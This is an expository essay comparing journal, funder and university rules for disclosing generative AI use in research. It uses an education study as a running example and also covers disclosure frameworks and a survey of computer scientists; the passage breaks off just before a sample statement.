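ICMJE asks each journal to have its own policy, so its recommendations set only a minimum. Authors also can't always tell who made the rules they have to follow. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of statistics and medical editors held in August 2026. One panellist's journal, *Statistics in Medicine*, follows the rules of its publisher, Wiley, while the *Annals of Statistics* had no rules specifically about AI and relied on its general standards for authorship and confidentiality.

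### Polishing the English

Policies disagree most over using AI to refine text. According to *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the editing company Enago, Wiley lets authors use AI for spelling, grammar and general editing without mentioning it, but requires them to report AI use that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript. The Science journals exempt editing for clarity altogether.

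Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* require authors to declare any use of AI to make substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of part of the text. Authors don't have to declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, or specialist assistive technology for people with disabilities if they use it only for accessibility.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, used to tell authors in *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* that they did not need to declare "AI assisted copy editing". Its current *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* tells them that they should.

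The current guidance isn't consistent. According to its section on authorship, authors should declare any AI copy editing. Its risk table, which also appears in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), classes language polishing as low-risk and includes only the comment that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", which sounds like encouragement. Under its core principles, authors are to report tool versions, dates of use, prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution. Depending on how much of the page they read, authors could reasonably leave out polishing or might submit a page of prompts.

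Elsevier's rule requires researchers who aren't fluent in English to report more than those who are. A native speaker who asks AI to catch typing errors has nothing to declare. The education researcher, who speaks English as a third language, will probably accept many sentences that AI has restructured and so has to print a declaration, although the ideas are just as much the researcher's own. Springer Nature's requirement is stricter, but it covers both researchers.

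Elsevier, Wiley, the Science journals and JAMA's publisher all expect researchers to declare AI translation. Elsevier also wants someone who knows both languages and the science to check the result. A researcher who translates a paper because they can't write it in English will need a colleague to check it.

### Sorting uses by risk

Springer Nature's table sorts AI uses into green, amber and red. Green uses support expression, organisation or efficiency without influencing scholarly judgement. Amber uses may influence interpretation or emphasis, so a person must verify the output and disclose it. Red uses are prohibited and include fabricating data or citations, handing peer review to a language model, and passing off AI-generated hypotheses or analyses as human work.

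Some amber uses become red only because the author does not disclose them. An author may use a model to suggest analytical methods, with oversight and disclosure, but may not use one to generate "core research reasoning" without disclosure.

The table is a poor guide for the homework study because it lists "data cleaning and deduplication" as green, along with language polishing. Dropping every pupil with a missing test score is a common step in cleaning data, but it fails Springer Nature's own test for a green use, which is that it doesn't influence scientific judgement. The researcher should treat it as amber despite the table's examples.

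Green and amber uses are also hard to separate in other cases. Comparing methodological options is green and recommending a statistical test is amber, but a researcher who asks a model to compare two tests will usually get a recommendation as well.

### References, images and opinion pieces

The JAMA Network, which publishes the medical journal *JAMA* and its sister titles, updated its AI rules for authors in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), from a US standards body for publishing, describes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, with reasons for the bans. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors may not use AI to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments, because the journals want human insight in these formats. They also may not use it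 to write replies to reviewers.

Editors had noticed a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people without expertise in the topic, and had received more papers with fabricated references. According to RheumNow, authors must not use AI to generate or even format references, and should use ordinary reference software instead. Yan and colleagues, whose panel included an associate editor of *JAMA*, say only that the journal discourages this use of AI.

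Other publishers have different rules on using AI to help with references. The *Science* journals let authors use it to search the literature and gather references without declaring it. Elsevier also allows this, but authors must declare any AI that selects, collates, generates or edits references. Asking a chatbot for ten studies on homework feedback could therefore break the rules at *JAMA*, require a declaration at an Elsevier journal and require none at *Science*.

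Elsevier's rules on AI images depend on whether the image counts as evidence. Authors may use AI to help make flow charts, timelines and diagrams of an experiment if they say so in the caption. They may use it to graph results only if the graph comes directly from the data by a method others can repeat. They may not use it to create or alter microscope images, X-rays or photographs of patients, because readers take these as a record of what the researchers observed.

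The Science journals don't allow authors to generate or edit illustrative diagrams with AI unless an editor agrees, but they do allow authors to edit charts of research data with AI if they declare it. Springer Nature generally refuses AI-generated images, citing copyright as a reason, but its ban doesn't cover tables, flow charts or simple graphs.

*The Lancet*, a medical journal that Elsevier owns, is stricter than its publisher. According to *2026 Lancet AI Guidelines*, a summary by the editing company Editage, authors may use AI to explore ideas for a figure but not to make one, unless the article is about AI's ability to produce artwork. They must also provide their prompts, where applicable. Manusights' *Lancet AI policy* adds that basic grammar checks need no declaration.

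### Philosophy journals

*Ethics*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published its AI policy in December 2025. The text appears in *Ethics Announces AI Policy* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Medical journals mostly want to know about AI use so that readers can judge a paper's reliability, while the editors of *Ethics* are more concerned with credit. They regard it as plagiarism to take sentences, or a list of objections to one's argument, from an AI tool and present them as one's own.

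An author who got an objection from a chatbot must say so, for example in a note giving the tool and the date. The objection may come from a philosopher whose work was in the chatbot's training text, in which case the author may also need to find and cite that philosopher.

The philosopher Fritz Allhoff objected in the comments that people can't always trace their ideas, since a published author may have forgotten that an idea came from a spouse or a student. Allhoff also suggested asking ChatGPT where its objections come from. Daniel Weltman, another philosopher, doubted that this would work, because training obscures the link between a source and an output. Weltman is probably right, but the author doesn't need to know how the model came by an objection. If a search finds the philosopher who published it first, the author can credit that person.

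Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, answered questions about borderline cases. He saw nothing dishonest in using ChatGPT to fix an awkward sentence, even without acknowledgement, because the ideas and words remain the author's. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had asked Claude to write the code for several diagrams in a paper, and Portmore thought the policy did call for a note about those.

The editors also say they may find content that didn't originate with the author less publishable, other things being equal. An author who discloses that a model supplied the best objection in the paper may therefore make the paper less likely to be published.

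The American Philosophical Society's press is stricter than any of the journals above. Under its *APS Press Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, it won't publish work whose arguments or style generative AI has affected, even if a historian only used a chatbot to smooth a few paragraphs.

### Journals that publish education research

Many education researchers publish in journals that follow their publisher's AI policy rather than one written for their field. *Learning and Instruction* follows Elsevier's, for example, and the *British Educational Research Journal* follows Wiley's. The *International Review of Research in Open and Distributed Learning* has its own policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under that policy, the main purpose of disclosure is to help readers understand how AI may have influenced the way the work was developed, organised, analysed or presented, not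 to name the tool.

The American Psychological Association (APA), which publishes the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, announced a policy on generative AI for its journals in February 2024. According to McMaster University, which quotes the policy, authors who use a generative model in drafting a manuscript must disclose it in the methods section and cite it. The policy does not cover grammar-checking software, citation software or plagiarism detectors. The APA has also required authors to upload the model's full output as supplementary material, which is more than almost any other publisher demands.

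APA's *Publication Rights Form* is harder to reconcile with this policy. In a single clause, authors declare that they have disclosed any AI used as research support and that they prepared the manuscript without help from any AI model. An author who drafted a section with ChatGPT and disclosed it, as the policy allows, can't truthfully make the second declaration. Anyone in this position should write to the editor before signing.

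The preprint *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* criticises the AI policies of the APA, the Association for Psychological Science and the publisher SAGE. It accepts the policies' aims, such as preventing fabrication and protecting confidentiality, but argues that they make oversimplified claims about language models and base distinctions between kinds of AI use on those claims.

### The journal rules compared

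None of the 49 policies that Manusights checked allows an AI system to be an author. In the table, "research use" means using AI to help produce or analyse the results, rather than to help write the text.

| Body | What authors disclose | Language editing | Where | Detail | Notable bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any AI used to produce the work | Acceptable, with no clear exemption | Cover letter and paper | Tool and purpose | Citing AI output as a primary source |
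| COPE | AI used for writing, images or data | No exemption | Methods or similar section | Tool and how it was used | AI as an author |
| Springer Nature | Any use | Declare it | AI Use Declaration; research use also in methods | Purpose; one passage adds version, dates and prompts | Most AI-generated images |
| *Science* journals | Drafting, translation, data analysis, code that changes what a program does | Exempt | Acknowledgements or methods, plus cover letter | Model and version | Illustrative images without permission |
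| Elsevier | Substantive help with the manuscript; research use | Basic checks exempt | Separate AI declaration; research use in methods | Tool, purpose and extent of oversight | Creating or altering primary research images |
| Wiley | Substantial editing, drafting or translation | Exempt | Methods, disclosure statement or acknowledgements | Description of the use | AI as a replacement for the author's writing |
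| JAMA Network | Everything beyond grammar and spelling | Grammar and spelling exempt | Acknowledgements; research use in methods | Tool, version, maker, dates, how and where used | Opinion pieces, letters, references, clinical images, replies to reviewers |
| *The Lancet* | Everything beyond basic checks | Basic checks exempt | Separate declaration; research use in methods | Tool, version, purpose, checks, prompts where applicable | Figures made directly by AI |
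| APA | Use of a generative model in drafting | Grammar-checking software exempt | Methods, with a citation | Includes the model's full output | AI as an author |
| *Ethics* | AI-generated text, images or ideas | Exempt, on the editor's reading | A note in the paper | Tool and how it was used | Presenting AI output as one's own |

Publishers differ on where the disclosure statement should appear, and Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) says authors make mistakes over this difference more often than any other. It advises researchers who move a paper to another publisher to rewrite the disclosure, not just change the journal's name.

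### What publishers and reviewers may do

Reviewers face tighter limits than authors because the manuscript isn't theirs. The JAMA Network forbids them to enter it into an external AI tool. Elsevier tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, but lets them use a private tool that doesn't keep or learn from what they type to improve the wording of their report or search the literature. Springer Nature is more open to secure tools that an institution has approved, but reviewers must do the evaluation themselves. *Ethics* doesn't let reviewers base any part of their assessment on an AI summary.

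Publishers use AI as well. Elsevier's staff use it to check whether submissions are complete, screen for integrity problems and help with copy editing. ICMJE wants journals that use AI for copy editing to say so in their information for authors.

Springer Nature has stricter disclosure rules for its authors than for itself. Some of its journals use in-house AI tools to generate key points, editorial summaries and plain-language summaries, which a person then edits and checks. The company promises to declare AI use on an individual article only where it goes beyond such extras. A researcher who uses AI to tidy the grammar of an abstract should declare it, but the publisher can put an AI-drafted summary next to that abstract without a note. The publisher explains the practice on its website, but few readers of an article will look there.

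### Penalties

ICMJE says that failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may count as misconduct. Nair, who writes for Enago, reports that COPE revised its retraction guidelines in August 2025 to include undisclosed AI involvement. A journal could therefore retract a published paper because its author did not disclose using a chatbot, although COPE only advises journals and leaves the decision to them.

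Journals and publishers set their own penalties. The Science journals may decline a manuscript if its authors used AI inappropriately, but their current guidelines don't repeat the 2023 threat to treat every violation as misconduct. *Ethics* may ban people from submitting or reviewing. Elsevier warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection.

Under its policy *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, *Polar Research*, a journal of Arctic and Antarctic science, rejects a paper if a reviewer or editor finds a reference that AI invented, and won't reconsider it unless the authors can show that the reference is genuine. It doesn't ask authors to declare AI copy editing. Its strictness about invented references is well placed, because anyone can check whether a reference exists, but nobody can reliably tell whether a chatbot shortened a sentence.

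Wiley has tried to reassure authors who fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use*, from UKSG, a British association of librarians and publishers, reports that AI use should not lead to automatic rejection and that editors should judge a paper's quality, integrity and transparency.

### Research funders

Funders judge proposals before there are any results. A proposal has to persuade reviewers that the applicants have a good idea and can carry it out, so funders care more than journals do about whose idea it is.

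The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research in March 2024, revised them in April 2025 and expects to keep updating them. It asks researchers to report AI tools that they used substantially. Its examples include interpreting data, reviewing literature, identifying research gaps and developing hypotheses, but using AI as a basic aid to writing doesn't count. The Commission also asks researchers to give the tool's name, version and date, say how it affected the work, and share prompts and outputs where relevant.

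Under the Commission's examples, having a model review the earlier studies for the homework study is a substantial use of AI, but having it polish the English is not. This is close to Mirończuk's distinction between cognitive and routine delegation. The Science journals take nearly the opposite approach, allowing researchers to search the literature with AI without reporting it.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation encourages applicants to indicate AI use in the project description and bars reviewers from using tools it hasn't approved, according to Kennesaw State University's guide. The National Institutes of Health is stricter. In July 2025, it announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas, and it limited each principal investigator to six applications a year. If it discovers such use after making an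 award, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry or end the grant. The cap suggests the agency was also worried about volume, since a model can draft proposals much faster than reviewers can read them.

In Britain, a group of funders including the medical charity Wellcome issued a joint statement in September 2023. Applicants must acknowledge any AI outputs in their applications, and reviewers must not put confidential applications into generative AI tools.

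A researcher could therefore win a European grant without mentioning AI polishing, then have to declare the same polishing to a Springer Nature journal. The National Institutes of Health would not accept a proposal if a model had developed much of it, but many journals would publish the resulting paper with a declaration of AI use.

### Universities

Universities often direct their researchers to publishers' rules. The University of Idaho's *Citing and Disclosing AI*, a library guide, warns that some disciplines may want a record of every use, while others may not ask about brainstorming or coding. It also notes that APA style credits the company that makes the AI as the author, while the Modern Language Association, whose style is common in literary studies, doesn't treat AI as an author. ICMJE also tells authors not to cite AI as an author. Citing OpenAI as the author of ChatGPT literally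 complies with that rule, because OpenAI is a company, but some medical editors may object.

Stony Brook University's guidance covers teaching as well as research. It offers sample sentences that people can adapt to disclose, for example, that they used AI to create or debug code for data analysis, or to prepare lecture slides for a course. Another is for declaring that AI generated none of a document's content. Anyone who uses AI should be ready to provide the prompts if an editor, reviewer or course instructor asks.

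Stony Brook's guidance is unusual because it treats slides and journal articles alike. It gives a lecturer who generates slides on the seasons a ready-made sentence for telling students that AI was used. A schoolteacher who generates a worksheet on the same topic is not bound by a journal's rules and may have no such sentence.

### One manuscript, four journals

Suppose the education researcher is considering four journals for the homework study: *Science Advances* (Science family), *Learning and Instruction* (Elsevier), *npj Science of Learning* (Springer Nature) and the *Journal of Educational Psychology* (APA). The table shows what the researcher would have to report in each.

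| What AI did | *Science Advances* | *Learning and Instruction* | *npj Science of Learning* | *Journal of Educational Psychology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised earlier studies | Nothing for the search; acknowledgements if its wording is in the paper | AI declaration | AI Use Declaration | Methods and a citation if it helped draft the paper |
| Polished the English | Nothing | AI declaration if it restructured sentences | AI Use Declaration | Probably methods and a citation |
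| Wrote the analysis code | Methods, with model and version | Methods, in detail | Methods, with a pointer in the declaration | Methods |

AI-written code is the only item that all four journals want described in the methods section. At *Science Advances*, the researcher might name the model and version in one sentence there and mention the code in the cover letter. At *Learning and Instruction*, the researcher would describe the code in the methods section and add Elsevier's standard declaration, which names the tool and the reason for using it and ends by stating that the authors take full responsibility.

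If a researcher used AI only to polish a paper's English, *Science Advances* would not require a disclosure statement, but *npj Science of Learning* would. *Learning and Instruction* would require one only if the changes went beyond basic corrections. At the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, the answer might depend on the software. Its policy exempts grammar checkers, but a chatbot that makes the same corrections is a generative model, and the policy doesn't make clear whether correcting a finished manuscript counts as "drafting" it.

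If *Science Advances* rejects the paper and the researcher sends it to *npj Science of Learning* without rewriting the disclosure statement, the paper breaks Springer Nature's rules, even though the researcher's use of AI hasn't changed. To rewrite the statement, the researcher has to remember how they used the AI, perhaps six months earlier, so it's worth keeping a short log from the start. Elsevier recommends recording tools, prompts and outputs, along with evidence of how the authors reviewed them, because editors may ask for it.

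None of these statements would reveal that the code dropped forty pupils. Readers would find out only if the paper reported how many pupils were tested and how many were analysed, which careful journals expected long before AI. Elsevier holds code to the same standards of validity and reproducibility whether or not AI helped write it, so a reviewer at *Learning and Instruction* could ask for both numbers without relying on an AI policy.

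## When should a researcher disclose, and what should the statement say?

Journals' rules on what researchers must declare differ too much to settle what readers need to know, which depends on what disclosure is for. Resnik and colleagues reject AI authorship but give four reasons why researchers should still report what AI did. They say disclosure gives credit fairly, helps other researchers evaluate and reproduce the work, leaves a record for anyone who has to investigate a problem, and promotes trust.

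In practice, disclosure serves reproduction, responsibility, credit and reliability. Evaluating a paper is different from repeating the study, so reliability and reproduction are separate aims, and trust mostly follows if all four are met. Each aim calls for different information and has its own disclosure threshold, the point at which a use of AI becomes large or important enough to report.

### Four reasons to disclose

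Other researchers can repeat a study only if they know how it produced its results. If the education researcher had used a model to mark the pupils' reading answers, the model would have been a measuring instrument, and another version might give different marks. The paper would need to give the model's version, the prompts and the dates of use. Hswen, who described *JAMA*'s approach on the panel that Yan and colleagues report, considers these details essential.

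In the homework study, the model wrote code, and anyone with the code and data can rerun the analysis without seeing the prompts. Publishing the code and data is more useful than describing the chatbot. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers with an AI disclosure don't reliably share code or data, even when the statement names the tool and its purpose.

Few policies mention that reproducing an analysis also requires knowing how many attempts the researcher made. Glickman, another member of the panel, pointed out that trying several models and then choosing one output can undermine the statistics. Suppose feedback has no real effect, and a researcher asks three models for an analysis and keeps whichever shows a clear benefit. A standard significance test gives a false positive 5% of the time, so with three independent analyses the chance of at least one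 is about 14%. The true figure would be lower because all three would use the same data, but readers still need to know the number of attempts.

A record of AI use also helps to establish who is responsible for a mistake. When invented references were found in the Newfoundland accord, nobody could say who had added them. The statement has to name the people who used AI, because an investigator can't tell whom to ask from "we used ChatGPT" in a paper with forty authors. Almost any use could introduce a mistake, so almost any use would need recording, but the authors could keep most of this record themselves and produce it if a problem arises.

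The point at which AI help deserves credit varies between fields. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that the credit due to software for improving grammar and style is becoming too small to need recognition, just as researchers don't acknowledge their word processor or the post office that carried their samples. Some of them had supported mandatory disclosure of such help before changing their minds. They allow that wording matters more in disciplines where writing is the hallmark of originality. When the concern is credit, readers need to know which ideas or passages came from the model, but its version number matters little.

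*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) suggests estimating the risk of an AI error by multiplying the probability that it passes undetected by the consequence of its spreading through the literature. If polishing and coding each have a 5% chance of leaving an unnoticed mistake, the coding carries far more risk, because a coding mistake might reverse the main result while a polishing mistake might overstate one sentence. Checking lowers the probability, so a useful disclosure statement describes the checks.

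| Purpose | Disclose when | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the work | AI, or something it made, is part of the method | Code and data; version and prompts if the results depend on them; number of attempts |
| Locating responsibility | An error in AI's part might need investigating | Who used the tool and who checked its output |
| Giving honest credit | Readers would otherwise credit the author with something AI supplied | Which ideas, analysis or wording came from AI |
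| Judging reliability | An undetected error is likely or serious enough to matter | The task and the checks |

People who disagree about disclosure often disagree about its main purpose. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) recommends disclosing AI use in statistics and code, but not in drafting, editing or translation. That makes sense if the aim is to judge the results, but much less sense to a philosopher who wants to know who wrote the sentences.

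### Intentional and substantial use

Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, try to set one threshold for all these purposes. They argue that disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when a researcher uses AI directly with a specific goal in mind. It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on the findings, or directly affects the content of the research or publication.

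They add three criteria, any one of which makes a use substantial:

- AI makes decisions that directly affect the results
- AI generates content, data or images
- AI analyses content, data or images

Mirończuk reports that Resnik and Hosseini divide other uses into two groups. They make disclosure optional for editing, finding references, brainstorming and getting feedback on existing ideas. They consider it unnecessary for incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase or using a larger system that contains a model.

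Under this rule, the researcher in the homework study must disclose the code, because it determined which pupils counted. The researcher must also disclose the literature summary, because the model analysed earlier papers and generated text about them. Disclosing the polishing of the English is optional. This is a better result than Springer Nature's table gives, because the table treats data cleaning as low-risk.

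Researchers have to disclose only intentional use, so they don't need to list every program with a model inside it, but use that affects the results can go unreported. For example, a statistics package might use a model by default to estimate missing scores. The effect on the results would be the same as if the researcher had asked a chatbot to estimate them. The ordinary rules on reporting missing data have to cover this case.

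### Translation and a suggested hypothesis

Suppose the education researcher had written the whole manuscript in their first language and had a model translate it. The model would then have written every published sentence, which counts as generating content under Resnik and Hosseini's criteria. But every idea would be the researcher's, and Back to Basics would not ask for disclosure.

Reliability is a reason to disclose AI translation. A translation can turn "feedback was associated with better reading" into "feedback improved reading", and reviewers who see only the English can't tell that the original was more cautious. The statement should therefore say who compared the translation with the original, which matters more than which model produced it.

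A hypothesis suggested by a model is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher asks a model why written feedback might help some pupils more than others. It offers ten explanations, and the researcher tests one of them, that feedback works best for pupils who reread their homework. This is brainstorming, so disclosure would be optional. But the chosen explanation also shaped what the study measured, so the model directly affected the content of the research, which would make disclosure mandatory.

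Credit is the clearer reason to disclose. If the paper presents the hypothesis as its own contribution, readers will assume that the author thought of it, so the author should say where it came from. The author doesn't need to mention the nine rejected ideas. Another researcher can repeat the test without knowing the source of the hypothesis, but does need to know whether the model was given the scores before proposing it. A model that has been given the scores can suggest an explanation that fits chance patterns in them, and testing that explanation on the same scores proves little.

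Editing is hard to classify for disclosure because it can turn into drafting. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and finds the criteria unclear. The author has to look at what changed, because the instruction given to the AI is a poor test on its own. Hosseini and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that the distinction is workable because AI delivers what users request, such as better grammar. They concede in a note that edited text can contain new errors.

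### AID, GAIDeT and DAISY

Several schemes can help researchers write a disclosure statement. Weaver introduced the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework in 2024 as an alternative to statements like "we used ChatGPT". *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) describes the framework's aim as making reports clear, consistent, short and partly machine-readable. A researcher using AID names the tool and describes its use under headings that follow the course of a research project.

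*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), introduces a taxonomy that treats AI use as handing over a task. *GAIDeT*, a blog post by the taxonomy's creators on Leiden Madtrics, explains that authors state the research stage, the task, the version of the tool and how they used its output, while the human researcher remains responsible. An online generator produces the declaration from their answers to simple questions.

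Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy* includes a sample declaration that the authors delegated the listed tasks "under full human oversight". The phrase gives readers little to judge, because every author will claim full oversight. A statement that someone had opened all the references would be more useful.

In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) describe DAISY, a web form they designed after reviewing publishers' policies and working with 11 academics. The form covers fewer activities than AID but has more questions about what the author did with the output.

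| Scheme | Tasks it covers | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| AID | Conceptualisation, methodology, information collection, data analysis, interpretation, visualisation, writing and editing, translation | Tool |
| GAIDeT | Tasks grouped by stage, from idea generation and literature search to writing | Tool version, use of the output, who is responsible |
| DAISY | Ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, language editing | Level of AI support (none, low, medium or high), tools, data shared with them, safeguards, human review, responsibility |

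Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested the DAISY form with 31 academics, who each wrote disclosure statements with and without it for a paper they had worked on. Statements written with DAISY were about twenty words (127 characters) longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Participants preferred DAISY's statements when they could edit them, and the extra detail didn't make them less comfortable.

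The researchers measured completeness, which is easier to assess than accuracy. A participant who had forgotten using AI for an analysis could write a statement that looked complete but left it out. Still, a list of activities can help people remember. One academic who helped design the form said at first that they would never think of declaring language help, then remembered asking AI for catchier titles.

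Authors who write their disclosure statement at submission have to rely on memory, which is a serious weakness. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people generated ideas and wrote, sometimes with AI. A week later, participants often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, and they did worst when they had mixed their work with AI's. This is another reason to keep a log of AI use from the start.

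These schemes overlap but don't match, so a researcher who switches between them has to classify the same work differently. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a consultation on a global reporting standard, led by a group that includes people who created existing frameworks. COPE and the International Science Council support it.

### What computer scientists expect and what they write

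The most detailed evidence on what readers want comes from Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, which examined the policies of 65 leading computer science conferences. Conferences in this field often play the role that journals play elsewhere. Only 35 had rules on disclosing AI. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from the rules of a large professional society, and 21 relied on those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

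The societies had changed their rules only slightly since 2023, although the tools had changed a great deal. None specified which details a statement must contain. ACM's sample sentence lists nearly everything AI could have produced, including text, tables, code, data and citations. ACM also advises authors to disclose if they are uncertain whether they need to.

Mohapatra and Pruthi then surveyed 109 researchers, who rated 21 research tasks from 1 (AI use need not be disclosed) to 5 (disclosure is always needed). They rated each task three times: with no information about human involvement, with the author doing most of the work and closely checking the output, and with AI doing most of the work under loose supervision.

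The average rating was 2.95, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Generating synthetic data (artificial data that stands in for real observations) scored 4.02, and proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54. Translation scored 3.31, cleaning a dataset 3.24, and writing or editing code 2.96. Finding relevant literature, at 2.46, and editing for readability were among the lowest.

Human involvement consistently affected ratings, which rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work and fell by slightly less when the author did. In data analysis, loose supervision raised the typical rating by more than close supervision lowered it. For ideas and research design, it was the other way round. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that people worry about errors when AI analyses data without much supervision, and are reassured about ideas when the author stays in charge. The concern about data analysis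 is reliability, while the concern about ideas seems to be more about credit.

These ratings are a rough guide. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer, and individual opinions varied widely. Most respondents were early in their careers. Of the 109, 70 had at most three years' research experience, and 56 had reviewed papers for less than a year. Editors, senior scientists and education researchers might answer differently.

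Mohapatra and Pruthi also analysed 13,867 disclosure statements, 12,577 from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and 1,290 from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify the statements, and its classifications closely matched those of human annotators on a sample.

Authors mostly disclosed the uses that respondents considered least important. Editing appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones, and code in 16.1% and 23.3%. Synthetic data, which respondents rated highest, appeared in only 2.1% and 2.5%, and translation was even rarer.

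The study doesn't show that researchers disclose minor uses of AI and hide major ones. Far more researchers polish their English with AI than generate synthetic data, so editing would dominate the disclosures even if everyone were honest. Mohapatra and Pruthi acknowledge that editing is probably more common. Their method also missed some disclosures, because they instructed Gemini to extract dedicated statements about preparing the ICLR manuscripts and to skip mentions of AI in the methods or experiments sections. An author who described synthetic data in the methods, where reviewers would look for it, might count as not having disclosed it.

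Their own paper illustrates the problem. In its disclosure statement, they say they used Claude Code to edit software, checked the result and take responsibility for it. The statement doesn't mention Gemini, which they used to classify all the statements, because the methods section covers that. Anyone who analysed only their disclosure statement would miss their most important use of AI.

The finding on responsibility is more secure, because a methods section seldom includes a statement accepting responsibility. Although 71% of respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so, or roughly one in five across both conferences. Respondents also wanted to know about human oversight (62%), but fewer than half wanted the name of the model, which journals nearly always require.

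One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors described in detail how they had used AI to polish the text, denied that it had shaped the research, and accepted full responsibility. The papers didn't share authors, and a leading AI-text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. Many authors may have asked a chatbot to write it, or they may have copied it from one another. Either way, it probably doesn't describe all 95 projects accurately.

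### A template and its limits

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended for those from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the rest. Their template starts with the mandatory tasks: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Authors say which of these they gave to AI, which they did not, and which don't apply. They then list any recommended tasks and, if they wish, optional ones. Finally, they explain how they checked the work and accept responsibility for it.

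Listing the mandatory tasks that AI didn't do makes non-use an explicit claim, though respondents considered this information the least necessary detail. If an editor later learns that a model proposed the hypothesis, they can point to a false statement, which is harder to excuse than an omission.

Researchers could easily copy the template unchanged, as 95 authors or teams have already done with a complete-looking statement. The section on checking is the best protection against this, because its suggested example, that two authors tested the code, is specific enough to be false in a paper where that didn't happen.

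The thresholds are less convincing. Disclosing code is only recommended, so a rule based on the thresholds would let the education researcher omit it. Even adding the half-point for loose supervision would raise its rating only to about 3.45, just short of mandatory. Resnik and Hosseini's rule works better here because it depends on whether the code affects the results, not on how many people worry about code.

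### Prompts, editors and readers

Some scholars want more than a statement. Kendall argues that authors should submit all their prompts and AI outputs, even if they used AI only for stylistic help. Kendall cites an academic who published on many unrelated topics and acknowledged that ChatGPT had "partially generated" an article. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant 1% of the text or nearly all of it.

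Earp and colleagues agree that such statements are uninformative but reject Kendall's remedy. Dishonest authors can omit or alter their prompts, and complying honestly may mean collecting hundreds of pages from several models. Reviewers would have to read it all, and few know how to judge an author's contribution from a chat log. Journals also don't ask human collaborators for their emails and every draft.

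They also worry that researchers who expect an audience will stop asking basic questions or trying out unpopular ideas. Song and colleagues found that some people who shared an AI account with others avoided personal topics, deleted conversations or opened separate accounts. Those users weren't writing academic papers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Earp and colleagues would have every paper include an AI declaration, even if no AI was used, and would require authors to share prompts only where a study's validity or reproducibility depends on them. This fits the homework study well. The researcher should publish the code but need not publish a transcript of the English corrections.

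When a study relies on an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of research tasks by itself, Resnik and colleagues want more technical detail. They say researchers should give the agent's name, version and training data, and state what it contributed, such as designing or running experiments. Most researchers can't fully describe the training data, because the companies that make leading models don't publish all of it. Researchers can at least record which decisions the agent made and which of those they reviewed.

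Recommendations also differ on who should see a statement, and when. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* recommends telling editors about every use at submission and telling readers only in proportion to the risk. For language help, Hosseini and colleagues instead propose a voluntary checkbox that becomes visible only after publication, because editors and reviewers may treat a paper less favourably if they guess that its author isn't a native English speaker.

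Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposal to hide disclosures of language support during peer review is a workable compromise. Reviewers need to know at once if AI wrote the code, because that affects what they should check, but they can judge the English by reading it.

### A poor statement and a good one

For the homework study, the education researcher might write:

> The author used ChatGPT to improve the clarity of this manuscript. The author reviewed the output and takes full responsibility for the content.

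This statement resembles thousands of published ones, and every word could be true. It includes the acceptance of responsibility that most conference statements lack. But it mentions only the use least likely to affect the findings and leaves out the literature summary and the code. "Reviewed the output" could mean anything from reading one paragraph to testing every calculation.

A better statement might look like this, with invented details:

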